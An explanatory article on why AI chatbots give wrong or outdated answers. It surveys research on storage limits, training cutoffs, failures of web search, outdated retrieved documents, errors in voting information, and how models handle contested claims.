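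The theory has more difficulty explaining invented publication references, for which chatbots have been notorious. A real paper usually appears in several places, such as its author's website, a journal's index and other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not contradict a lower bound on errors, since models can always do worse than the minimum. But something else must then cause the errors. They suggest that a neural network is less reliable than a database built from the same text. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity as a cause.

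### Limited storage

Researchers measure a model's capacity by training it on random data, which it can reproduce only by storing it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used invented biographies with random birth dates, universities and employers, and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store what each model recalled. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit for models trained on each fact 100 times.

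Other set-ups give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of models and estimated about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 trillion bits. That is enough for more than 200 billion founding years at nine bits each, ignoring the bits needed to link each year to its museum. Total capacity is therefore unlikely to be why a large model gets a museum's founding year wrong. The more serious limits are that facts compete with everything else in the training text, and that a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times to store it.

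Allen-Zhu and Li measured this competition by mixing their biographies with useless text. When the useless text was seven times as long, the models' capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts they had seen 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts they had seen 1,000 times. Labelling the useful text, as a web page carries the name of its site, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to 2.

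*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that models trained on a list of facts fewer than 35 times memorised almost none of them accurately. A founding year that appears on two web pages is repeated far less than that, unless the developer reuses those pages many times during training.

Training also favours common facts. It lowers the average prediction error over the whole text, so storing a fact that appears a million times helps far more than storing one that appears twice. We should therefore expect a model with limited capacity to store facts that appear more often than some threshold and lose most of the rest.

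*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) measured such a cutoff. The researchers divided 10,000 invented biographies into 100 groups and mixed them into ordinary web text, with some groups appearing much more often than others. For each model, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. The cutoff was lower for larger models, and the fitted curve implies that a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

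Li uses a cutoff of this kind to explain why accuracy rises with the logarithm of a model's size. Mentions are spread very unevenly across facts. Suppose there are a billion facts, and the second most common appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The top million are only 0.1% of the facts but receive about 68% of the mentions. A model that stores the top ten million covers about 78% of the mentions, and each further tenfold increase adds about 11 points. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines a model's size and a topic's frequency in a single formula for predicting recall.

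Limited storage explains why a model loses facts, and it may also explain why the model then gives a confident wrong answer instead of a hesitant one. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a model that has to rate how likely each claim is to be true and has too little memory to store every fact exactly. Guo and Li prove that the best use of the memory is to give the same high rating to all the true claims and some of the false ones. With b bits per fact, the share of false claims that get the high rating is 1/2ᵇ. At 5 bits per birthday, about 11 of a person's 364 wrong dates would get the same high rating as the right one. At 10 bits, only about one person in three would have such a wrong date.

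Guo and Li saw roughly this pattern when they trained tiny models on random strings and fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on random numbers and real ISBNs. The models rated some false strings as highly as the true ones, so a stricter threshold would have rejected true strings too. These models were trained specifically to rate claims, so the result is only suggestive for chatbots.

### Where the explanations differ

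The two explanations often lead to the same prediction, because a rarely stated fact is more likely both to be missing from the training text and to be lost from the model's memory. Their predictions differ in the following cases.

| Case | If missing facts are the cause | If limited storage is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The text states a fact a few times | A model could recall it | The model will often fail to recall it |
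| The developer trains a larger model on the same text | Unavoidable errors stay the same | Errors become fewer |
| The developer adds text with new facts | Errors become fewer | The new facts compete for space with the old |

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine both causes in one formula. A model sees the answers to M out of N questions, each with K equally likely answers, and has B bits in which to store them:

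error rate ≥ (M/N) × D(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

D(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate on the facts the model has seen, given B/M bits for each. The first part of the formula covers facts the model saw but could not store accurately, and the second covers facts it never saw. In one of their calculations, 5,000 questions have ten possible answers each, and the memory holds 160 bits, enough for 48 answers. If the model sees 50 facts, its minimum error rate on them is 1.1%. If it sees 2,000 and spreads its memory evenly over them, the minimum rises to 78.7%, although the error rate over all 5,000 questions falls from 89.1% to 85.5%. A model could instead store 48 of the 2,000 answers exactly and guess the rest. It would still get most of the 2,000 wrong, but the extra facts would not make the 48 stored answers less accurate.

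To test this, Wang and colleagues taught existing models random digits for invented names, storing the new facts in add-on modules of different sizes. On names the models had never seen, the error rate stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. On names they had seen, the error rate started low and rose as the number of facts grew, but larger modules could hold more facts before it rose. Both causes, missing facts and limited capacity, therefore produce errors in real models, at least with artificial facts. The models also began to fail on reworded questions before they failed on the original wording, so a model may store a fact well enough to answer one version of a question but not another.

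Evidence from real facts suggests that how much a model can store matters a lot. The BLOOM models all learned from the same collection of text, so the same facts were missing for all of them. Yet Li notes from Kandpal and colleagues' results that the models' accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with size, which missing facts alone cannot explain. But increasing a model's size would not help it answer when a museum was founded if the training text never included the year.

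## How recent a fact is

A museum's founding year doesn't change, so a model that has learned it will stay right. The name of a football club's coach can go out of date within weeks, and people may use a model for a year or more after its training cutoff. This can happen even when a fact appears often in the training data, because a model trained on thousands of pages that name the previous coach will have learned the outdated name very well.

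### New events, changed facts and thin coverage

Recency causes errors in three ways. Suppose a model's training text ends on 30 June 2026. In May 2026, a club replaces Moreau, its coach of six years, with Lindqvist, and in September it replaces Lindqvist with Okafor. In December, someone asks the model about the club with web search switched off.

| Problem | Question asked in December | Likely wrong answer |
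|---|---|---|
| The event happened after the cutoff | What was the score last Saturday? | An invented score |
| The fact has changed since the cutoff | Who is the coach? | Lindqvist |
| Few documents had described the fact by the cutoff | Who was the coach in early June? | Moreau |

Saturday's score can't be in the model's training text, because the match took place after that text ended. The model may have learned that Lindqvist was the coach, but that answer has been out of date since September. The training text probably contains the answer to the question about early June, but only in a few weeks of reports, compared with six years of reports about Moreau.

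Lindqvist and Moreau are both stale answers to the question of who coaches the club now. If the model named someone who had never coached the club, the answer would be invented. Most tests mark both kinds of answer as wrong, but stale answers are harder to catch. A user who looks up an invented coach will find no report of the appointment, while one who looks up Lindqvist will find plenty of genuine reports and may take them as confirmation.

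The theory of Kalai and colleagues does not cover stale answers, since in it each question has one correct answer that never changes. Limited storage does not explain them either, because a model can perfectly store a fact that later goes out of date.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model with a stated cutoff of December 2023 may not know what happened in November 2023, because most pages collected from the web at any given time are older. The effective cutoff can therefore be much earlier than the stated one. Researchers estimate it by asking the model about dated facts and finding the date after which its accuracy drops.

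Qian and colleagues built FinDendro, a test of dated US financial facts, for this purpose and published it in October 2026. It contains 2,226 facts: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate policy. Without access to search, the models had to choose among four values for each figure or price, and among a rise, a cut and no change for interest rates. The answer key uses the figures published at the time, not later revisions.

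The researchers excluded figures and prices that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, which left 1,340 facts. Guessing would score about 27% on these. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over two quarters at a time, and judged that its knowledge ended in the last quarter in which this average stayed more than halfway from chance to the model's 2015–2020 accuracy.

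The accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, fell to chance for facts from after the second quarter of 2021. Its effective cutoff for this kind of fact was therefore ten quarters earlier than the stated one. GPT-5's measured and stated cutoffs were both in the third quarter of 2024.

These dates apply to precise monthly figures, and the same model may know other things up to a later date. Llama-3.3-70B got only 43% of the 1,340 facts right, so it had not learned such figures well even for earlier years. It may well know about the World Cup final in December 2022, which far more people wrote about than that month's mortgage rate. A model probably has a different effective cutoff for each kind of fact, depending on how quickly and how often people write about it.

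Weak scores on recent facts can reflect the subject of the questions as well as how recent the facts are. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* tested 30 open-weight models on French quiz questions, and their average accuracy ranged from 49% to 61% depending on the period the questions covered. But the questions about recent decades included more popular culture and news, which were among the models' worst subjects.

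*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models on medical recommendations that experts had later reversed, such as the routine use of vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures. All 12 models scored at or near 100% when the reversal was years older than the model. When the reversal was recent, accuracy fell to 61% for a small Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The drop was statistically significant for ten of the 12 models, though the recent reversals may also have been harder questions.

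### What models claim to know

An outdated model would do less harm if it could indicate where its knowledge ends. Qian and colleagues tested whether models can do this by offering each possible answer twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a guess. The table compares the models' claims to know a value with their accuracy when they only had to choose one.

| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
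|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 knew 76% of the facts by this measure but claimed to know only 38%. The gap was widest for share prices, where it chose the right price 59% of the time and claimed to know it 5% of the time. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51 as its guess.

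GPT-5 may still have judged itself correctly, because choosing a price from a list of four is much easier than recalling it. A person who vaguely remembers Intel's share price might also choose the right one and call it a guess. The two percentages also come from slightly different sets of questions, since the share of claims covers all 2,226 facts. Still, 61% is far above chance, so GPT-5 often had the information when it answered "I don't know".

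The smaller models made the opposite mistake and claimed too much knowledge. The two Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored little better than chance. Llama-3.3-70B kept claiming knowledge of facts up to the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters after its measured knowledge ended, while GPT-5's claims stopped in the same quarter as its knowledge. Llama's mistake is more dangerous for users because it leads to confident wrong answers about the period in which its knowledge is weakest.

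Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as if the date were just before the event in question. People who test AI systems on past financial markets use such instructions to keep a model from using hindsight. The instruction reduced how often GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%.

### Whether models know what year it is

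A system needs today's date and an estimate of when its knowledge ends to recognise that an answer may be out of date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested for such an estimate using verb tenses. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and if the year is well into the future, it should predict "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future forms are more likely than past ones.

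For 13 open-weight models that had only been through the first stage of training, the year implied by the tense test differed from the end of the training text by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which estimates the cutoff from how well a model predicts documents of different dates, was off by 2.71 years. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, a monthly version of the tense test gave April 2023 and the older method gave May 2019. A model's grammar can therefore reflect the end of its training text fairly accurately, even if its knowledge of facts fades much earlier.

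The researchers also asked models directly what year it was. They followed two models through training, and both answered inconsistently until developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions. After that, both consistently answered 2023, the year their training text ended. When the prompt specified a different year, models gave that year in 94.6% of trials but changed their verb tenses to match in only 1.7%.

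These were small models, and the leading chatbots may behave differently. But the result suggests that putting today's date in the prompt does not update the model's other knowledge. A chatbot can correctly state that it is December 2026 and then name a coach who left in September. The date helps only if the system uses it to work out that a coach's name from six months ago needs checking.

### How far search solves the problem

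Web search can help, because a news report can supply what the training text lacks. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well this works by putting 2,100 questions to six AI systems with web search switched on. On each of 14 days in February 2026, an AI model wrote 25 questions for each of six regional services of BBC News, based on that day's top stories. Each question had five possible answers and asked for a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation.

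| System | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

All of these systems had training cutoffs before the test began, so search must account for much of their success. To measure how much, Suzgun and colleagues repeated the questions about the United States and Canada with search switched off. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's errors rose from about one to about 12 in each day's 25 questions.

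Without search, the systems got 51% to 61% of the questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Many of the stories concerned people and disputes the models had already learned about, so they could often infer the most likely option. This suggests that choosing from five options made the test considerably easier than a real conversation.

The researchers checked this on one day in April by asking the same questions with and without the options. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, so the error rate more than doubled. The drop was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. The systems ranked in the same order both ways, so the original scores are fair for comparing them but a poor guide to how often a user will get a wrong answer.

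### Why searches fail

Suzgun and colleagues used three AI models to sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the system had not found the relevant information. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a source on the same topic that gave different details. Together, these retrieval problems made up 71.5% of the errors. Only 3.3% came from misreading a correct source. All three models agreed on just over half of the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain, but retrieval problems outnumber all other causes by a wide margin.

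Retrieval problems also seem to explain most of the systems' difficulty with Hindi. Average accuracy was 79% on questions from BBC Hindi and between 89% and 91% on each of the other five services. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Suzgun and Zou's own summary, puts the error rate of the five strongest systems at about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere. The systems wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English sources. English Wikipedia was the site they cited most often for Hindi questions.

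One question was about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while an English-language industry site gave 10–12%. One system answered 10%, which the researchers counted as an error because the BBC article was the answer key. But a user who only wanted the share might have been no worse off with 10%, so some of these errors are disagreements between sources.

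Two other things may have widened the gap. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which the systems handled badly in every language, but Hindi still trailed the other languages when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

The BBC is a favourable source for such a test because search engines index it thoroughly and other outlets usually cover the same stories. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 90% without citing the BBC once, probably because the BBC restricts automated access to its site and the facts were available elsewhere. News of a new coach at a fourth-division club may appear only on the club's website and in one local paper, and a system that misses both can't find the answer. But the researchers asked about fine details of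 each story, and the exact wording of a quotation is harder to get right than the name of a coach. The scores therefore mainly show how well search handles well-covered news, and it is likely to do worse on news that only a few sources report.

### Questions that contain a mistake

People often get details of the news wrong when they ask about it. A fan might ask why a club fired its coach when the coach had in fact resigned. Suzgun and colleagues tested four of the systems on 100 questions, each containing one subtle false detail. They also added a sixth option, that there was not enough information to answer.

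| System | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy with a false detail | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | between 88% and 96% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were. The BBC had described the nine people who died, and one of the answer options repeated that description. A system that matched the wording without checking whom it referred to would choose that option. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of the questions, and its accuracy was 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing.

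Detecting the mistake and answering correctly were different skills. Gemini 3 Pro detected more of the false details than Grok 4 but gave fewer correct answers. Detection still has some value when the final answer is wrong, because the system can tell the user that something in the question looks mistaken.

The figures show that a system can score above 90% on questions without errors and still fail on many that contain a small error. They don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in practice, because the researchers designed the flawed questions to trick chatbots, and ordinary users' mistakes may be easier to spot. The test also used only English questions from four days of news.

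### When search finds an outdated page

In Suzgun and colleagues' test, outdated information and confusion over dates accounted for only 1.8% of the errors, though some of the answers taken from the wrong source probably involved dates too. A low figure is unsurprising for same-day news, because there is rarely an older answer for the system to find, whereas there often is for a question about a coach, a law or a medical treatment.

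Ahmed and colleagues studied how retrieving an outdated answer affects a system. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. For each one, they wrote a short document, based on an official source, that gave the old answer. They then counted how often the outdated document made a model switch to a wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any document.

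In an experiment with one Llama and one Qwen model, an outdated document overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's, even though the document showed its year and the prompt did not tell the models to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Each percentage is based on only about 50 questions. In a separate test of a newer model, GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that the model had got right without it.

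Developers have good reason to tell a model to follow a document, even if it may seem unfair to then mark the model wrong for doing so. The instruction stops the model from falling back on an unreliable memory. When the document was up to date, the models followed it in 97% to 100% of cases. The instruction therefore helps when the search results are current and does harm when they are not.

Showing models the dates helped little. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and showed models the same old document twice, changing only the supposed date of the question. The advice still applied on one date and had expired on the other, but the models' answers changed only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50,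 depending on the format.

A system needs to know whether a page still applies, but a publication date shows only how old the page is. For example, a reader can see that a report that the coach, Moreau, has signed a new contract is from 2024, but has to learn from another source that he left in May 2026.

Dates are more useful for choosing which documents to show the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a program that ranked documents by both relevance and recency, and it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The program made little difference when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

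### Questions about voting

Voting rules are a good practical test because they change between elections and old versions stay online. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six AI models in June 2026 with web search available. The study was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies extremism and online manipulation. It put 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask to the models for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish. Unlike most tests, it counted outdated answers separately from other wrong ones.

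In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% left out something a voter might need, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way. Outdated answers made up about half of the clear errors. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated answers to 20% of the English questions and often treated 2025 as the current election cycle.

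Some of the errors could cause people to lose their vote. In Arizona, voters used to have five business days after an election to fix a problem with the signature on their ballot. For 2026, the limit is five calendar days, which can end sooner. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that officials could not reject a postal ballot just because the voter had written the wrong date on the envelope. All six models described the earlier rule as current in at least one of the two languages.

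In 2024, Minnesota relaxed its rules on who can witness an absentee ballot, but several models still gave the old requirement when tested about two years later. Models can keep giving an outdated rule long after it changes if enough pages still describe it.

Having search available was not always enough. When answers cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched, only about a third were complete. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, and the share that were outdated or inaccurate rose from 12% to 18%.

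De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They also asked each question only once per model and language, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

A much larger test gave similar results. Innovating for the Public Good, a US non-profit, commissioned an analysis of answers from seven AI chatbots and search tools about 63 election races. The analysis had covered 151,872 answers by late October, as the non-profit and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the October results, as reported by the US broadcaster NPR. Of the answers about how, when and where to vote, 13.9%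 were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude.

Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its programming interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The non-profit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website.

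Some errors come from the web. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 voter guides that six chatbots had written for addresses across the United States. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited websites with wrong information, and some of those sites appeared to have used AI to write it. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore cite false information that another AI system made up.

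Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving a chatbot current data directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a connection between ChatGPT and Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles voting rules with state and local officials and tracks changes to them. Schaul and Duncan found that such partnerships had not prevented significant errors. The partnerships also require someone to keep the facts current. For most of the changing facts that people ask about, including who coaches a small football club, a chatbot can only search the open web.

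## Whether a fact is contested

When credible sources disagree, a model has no single right answer to give, even if it has plenty of text about the subject. For example, many studies have found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among non-drinkers. Critics argue that some of the non-drinkers had quit drinking because they were already ill, which would make moderate drinking look healthier than it is.

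### Kinds of disagreement

A question is contested when credible sources interpret it the same way but give incompatible answers. Sources can also seem to disagree for other reasons, and each reason calls for a different kind of reply.

| Kind of question | Example | Why sources differ | A good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | Does moderate drinking harm the heart? | Experts weigh the evidence differently | Explains where the evidence points and why some experts disagree |
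| Ambiguous | How many people live in Cleveland? | They mean different places, areas or years | Asks which one the user means, or answers for each |
| Settled, but surrounded by false claims | Why did Ukraine bomb a historic monastery in June 2026? | Some of them are mistaken or lying | Corrects the false claim |
| Question of value | Is a glass of wine worth a small risk to health? | People care about different things | Sets out what the user might consider |

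The monastery question comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Russia shelled the monastery, but Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. A program that only counted the pages giving each answer could misclassify this as a real dispute.

One question can belong to several of these kinds. The drinking question is partly ambiguous, because health authorities define "moderate" differently and "harms the heart" could refer to heart attacks or to an irregular heartbeat. Some of the disagreement disappears once the user says what they mean by each term. If the user asks "Should I drink?", the answer also depends on how much they enjoy drinking.

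### What an accurate answer would be

Nobody can yet say with certainty what moderate drinking does to the heart, but people can check whether a reply describes the evidence correctly.

According to NPR, OpenAI's guidelines for its models call for "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support", while Anthropic said its chatbot Claude is designed "to note when claims are disputed".

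The main argument for naming the best-supported view is that people usually ask because they have something to decide. A list of studies on each side leaves the hardest part, weighing them, to the person least equipped to do it. Giving both sides equal space also makes a fringe view look stronger than it is, and lets a campaign create an apparent dispute just by publishing many pages.

The argument for reporting the disagreement is that the best-supported view is sometimes wrong, as the medical reversals collected by Ahmed and colleagues show. A user who sees only that view can't tell whether the evidence favors it slightly or overwhelmingly. To name the best-supported view, the system also has to identify it, and models often judge sources by features that have little to do with the evidence.

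A good reply can usually state which way the evidence leans, how strongly, and what the dissenting experts object to. The more one-sided the evidence is, the less space the dissent deserves. Presenting the monastery as a matter of debate would be an error, and so would giving a one-word verdict on drinking.

### How training settles a disagreement

Suppose 60% of the texts that answer the drinking question describe moderate drinking as harmful and 40% describe it as harmless. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards these proportions, so the model gives the two answers probabilities of about 60% and 40%. A system that always picks the most likely answer will then say "harmful" every time. Most chatbots pick with some randomness, so they may occasionally say "harmless" instead. In both cases, the user sees no sign of the disagreement. The model can also learn what is effectively a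 third answer from texts that describe the evidence as mixed.

It would be reassuring if models preferred true statements to false ones that were equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text the mistakes were random, and in another they all followed the same false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then measured how much of the probability went to the correct solution:

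share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the mistakes in the text were random, which is a modest preference for the correct solution. It scored 49%, showing no preference, when the mistakes followed a consistent false rule. In a related experiment, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters scored 54–57% with random mistakes and 49–51% with the consistent rule. Models below 86 million parameters showed no preference in the main experiment, but the measure could have missed a small one.

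If half the texts a model learns from give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over ten different mistakes, the right answer gets 50% of the probability and each mistake gets 5%. The model will then choose the right answer because it is the most probable, even without any preference for truth. Scattered mistakes therefore do little harm to a model's answers, but a falsehood that many texts repeat in the same form can be as probable as the truth.

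When one version was more common, the model usually rated it as more likely. If 60% of the solutions followed the consistent false rule, the model rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of pairs, and at 80%, in 90% of pairs. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for example by changing every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and models trained on an equal mix of original and altered text did not rate the originals as more likely.

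In one exception, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct version 56% when the false rule affected only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The paper's title refers to the idea that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but the revised version withdraws the claim that the experiments support this idea.

Each side of the drinking debate makes much the same claim in text after text, so its claim is more like the consistent rule than the random mistakes. If the results carry over from small models doing mathematics to chatbots answering health questions, a chatbot's default answer will depend heavily on which side has published more.

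The style of a text also affects which of two conflicting claims a model favours. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, further trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on texts about 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of facts, and five in another style gave an incompatible set. The model favoured the newspaper-style version over the novel-style one in 64% of comparisons and over the social media version in 61%. It favoured correctly spelled text over badly spelled text in 60%. Newspaper style had no advantage over the style of scientific reports.

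The model probably acquired these preferences during pretraining. The researchers suspected that models come to favour the kinds of text that agree with most other text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and added texts that supported one group's facts more often than the other's. The model then favoured that group's version even of facts about other people, for whom none of the added texts supported either side. When both groups had equal support, it showed almost no preference.

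Repetition therefore raises the probability the model assigns to a claim and makes the model favour the sources that repeat it on other subjects too. Both effects occur whether or not the claim is true, although sources that agree with most others are often more reliable.

### When search results disagree

A system that searches the web finds sources that disagree, and not only on controversial subjects. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) retrieved up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 questions that earlier researchers had labelled unambiguous. They paid people to check the results for conflicting answers, which turned up for about a quarter of the questions. For example, results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album suggested 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

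Far fewer than a quarter of such questions are contested in the sense used here, because the researchers counted a conflict whenever someone who read only one result would answer differently from someone who read another. That includes conflicts caused by plain mistakes and outdated pages. When people had to choose between the answers, their most common reason was that more pages supported the one they chose.

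Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models choose between conflicting sources. They collected questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages that argued for "yes" or "no". They gave a model one paragraph from each side, told it to use only that text, and recorded which side it took. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model agreed with it.

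The win rate depended mostly on how closely the paragraph matched the question. Adding an opening line that said the text was about that question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered the win rate. The models were from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

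Newer models take some account of who published a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with invented sources and found that the models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

The order of the sources can also affect the answer. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models contradictory answers from a reliable source and an unreliable one. When the sources were Encyclopaedia Britannica and Reddit, putting Britannica first lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 to 22 percentage points and raised Llama 3.3 70B's by 9 to 24. A chatbot's answer about drinking could therefore depend on the order in which a search engine lists the pages.

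### Measuring whether an answer reflects the conflict

The usual way to check an answer against its sources is to split it into claims and count how many have support. An answer that presents only one side of a dispute can get a perfect score this way, because at least one source supports each claim. In June 2026, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, proposed two measures that also count the sources on the other side. An AI model labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim, and the measures are then:

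CS-C = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

CS-R = the average over all claims of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

CS-C measures how many of the claims are disputed, and CS-R measures how much of the evidence is against them. Lower scores are better for both. The invented example below shows the scores for a reply about drinking that draws on six documents.

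| Claim in the reply | Supporting | Contradicting | In conflict? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate drinking protects the heart | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Moderate drinkers have fewer heart attacks than non-drinkers | 4 | 1 | Yes | 0.20 |
| Heavy drinking damages the heart | 6 | 0 | No | 0.00 |
| Studies disagree about whether moderate drinking protects the heart | 6 | 0 | No | 0.00 |

Two of the four claims are in conflict, so CS-C is 0.50. CS-R is the average of the ratios, 0.175. The last claim scores well because a document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it. In an example from the paper, four of six claims were in conflict, so CS-C was 0.67. CS-R was 0.38.

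To test the labelling, the researchers built ConflictBench from 2,293 existing examples that paired claims with sets of documents. Of these examples, 1,280 contained a conflict. Some conflicts were differences of opinion, while others came from ambiguous questions or from false passages that earlier researchers had planted. In 93% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether there was a conflict. In a sample of 50 apparent errors, 28 were mistakes in the benchmark's own labels. Detecting a conflict is therefore fairly easy for a current model. Some systems use such conflicts to decide how to handle a question.

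Writing a balanced answer seems harder. The researchers took 100 contentious questions from Wan and colleagues' collection and asked models to write a three-paragraph report on each, using the conflicting passages. One prompt did not mention conflicts, a second briefly advised the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules for attributing claims and pointing out disagreements.

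| Prompt | GPT-5.4 Mini, CS-C | GPT-5.4 Mini, CS-R | GPT-5.4 Nano, CS-C | GPT-5.4 Nano, CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of conflicts | 0.513 | 0.146 | 0.527 | 0.152 |
| Brief advice | 0.504 | 0.142 | 0.510 | 0.145 |
| Detailed rules | 0.502 | 0.141 | 0.512 | 0.146 |

About half of the claims were in conflict no matter which prompt the models got. The largest improvement in CS-C was less than two percentage points, and the detailed rules made the score slightly worse for the Chinese model Qwen3-32B.

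The measure may explain part of this. Suppose a report states that one study found a benefit and another found harm. If the program splits this into two claims, each may count as conflicting, although the report as a whole is balanced. The detailed rules encourage this kind of sentence, so the reports may have improved more than the scores did.

Pointing out specific conflicts worked better than general advice. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% correctly with search results alone and 86.8% when also told to take account of the evidence. It got 89.0% when the researchers showed it the conflicts behind its first answer and let it answer again. Three other models improved on their first answers by 1 to 2.4 points.

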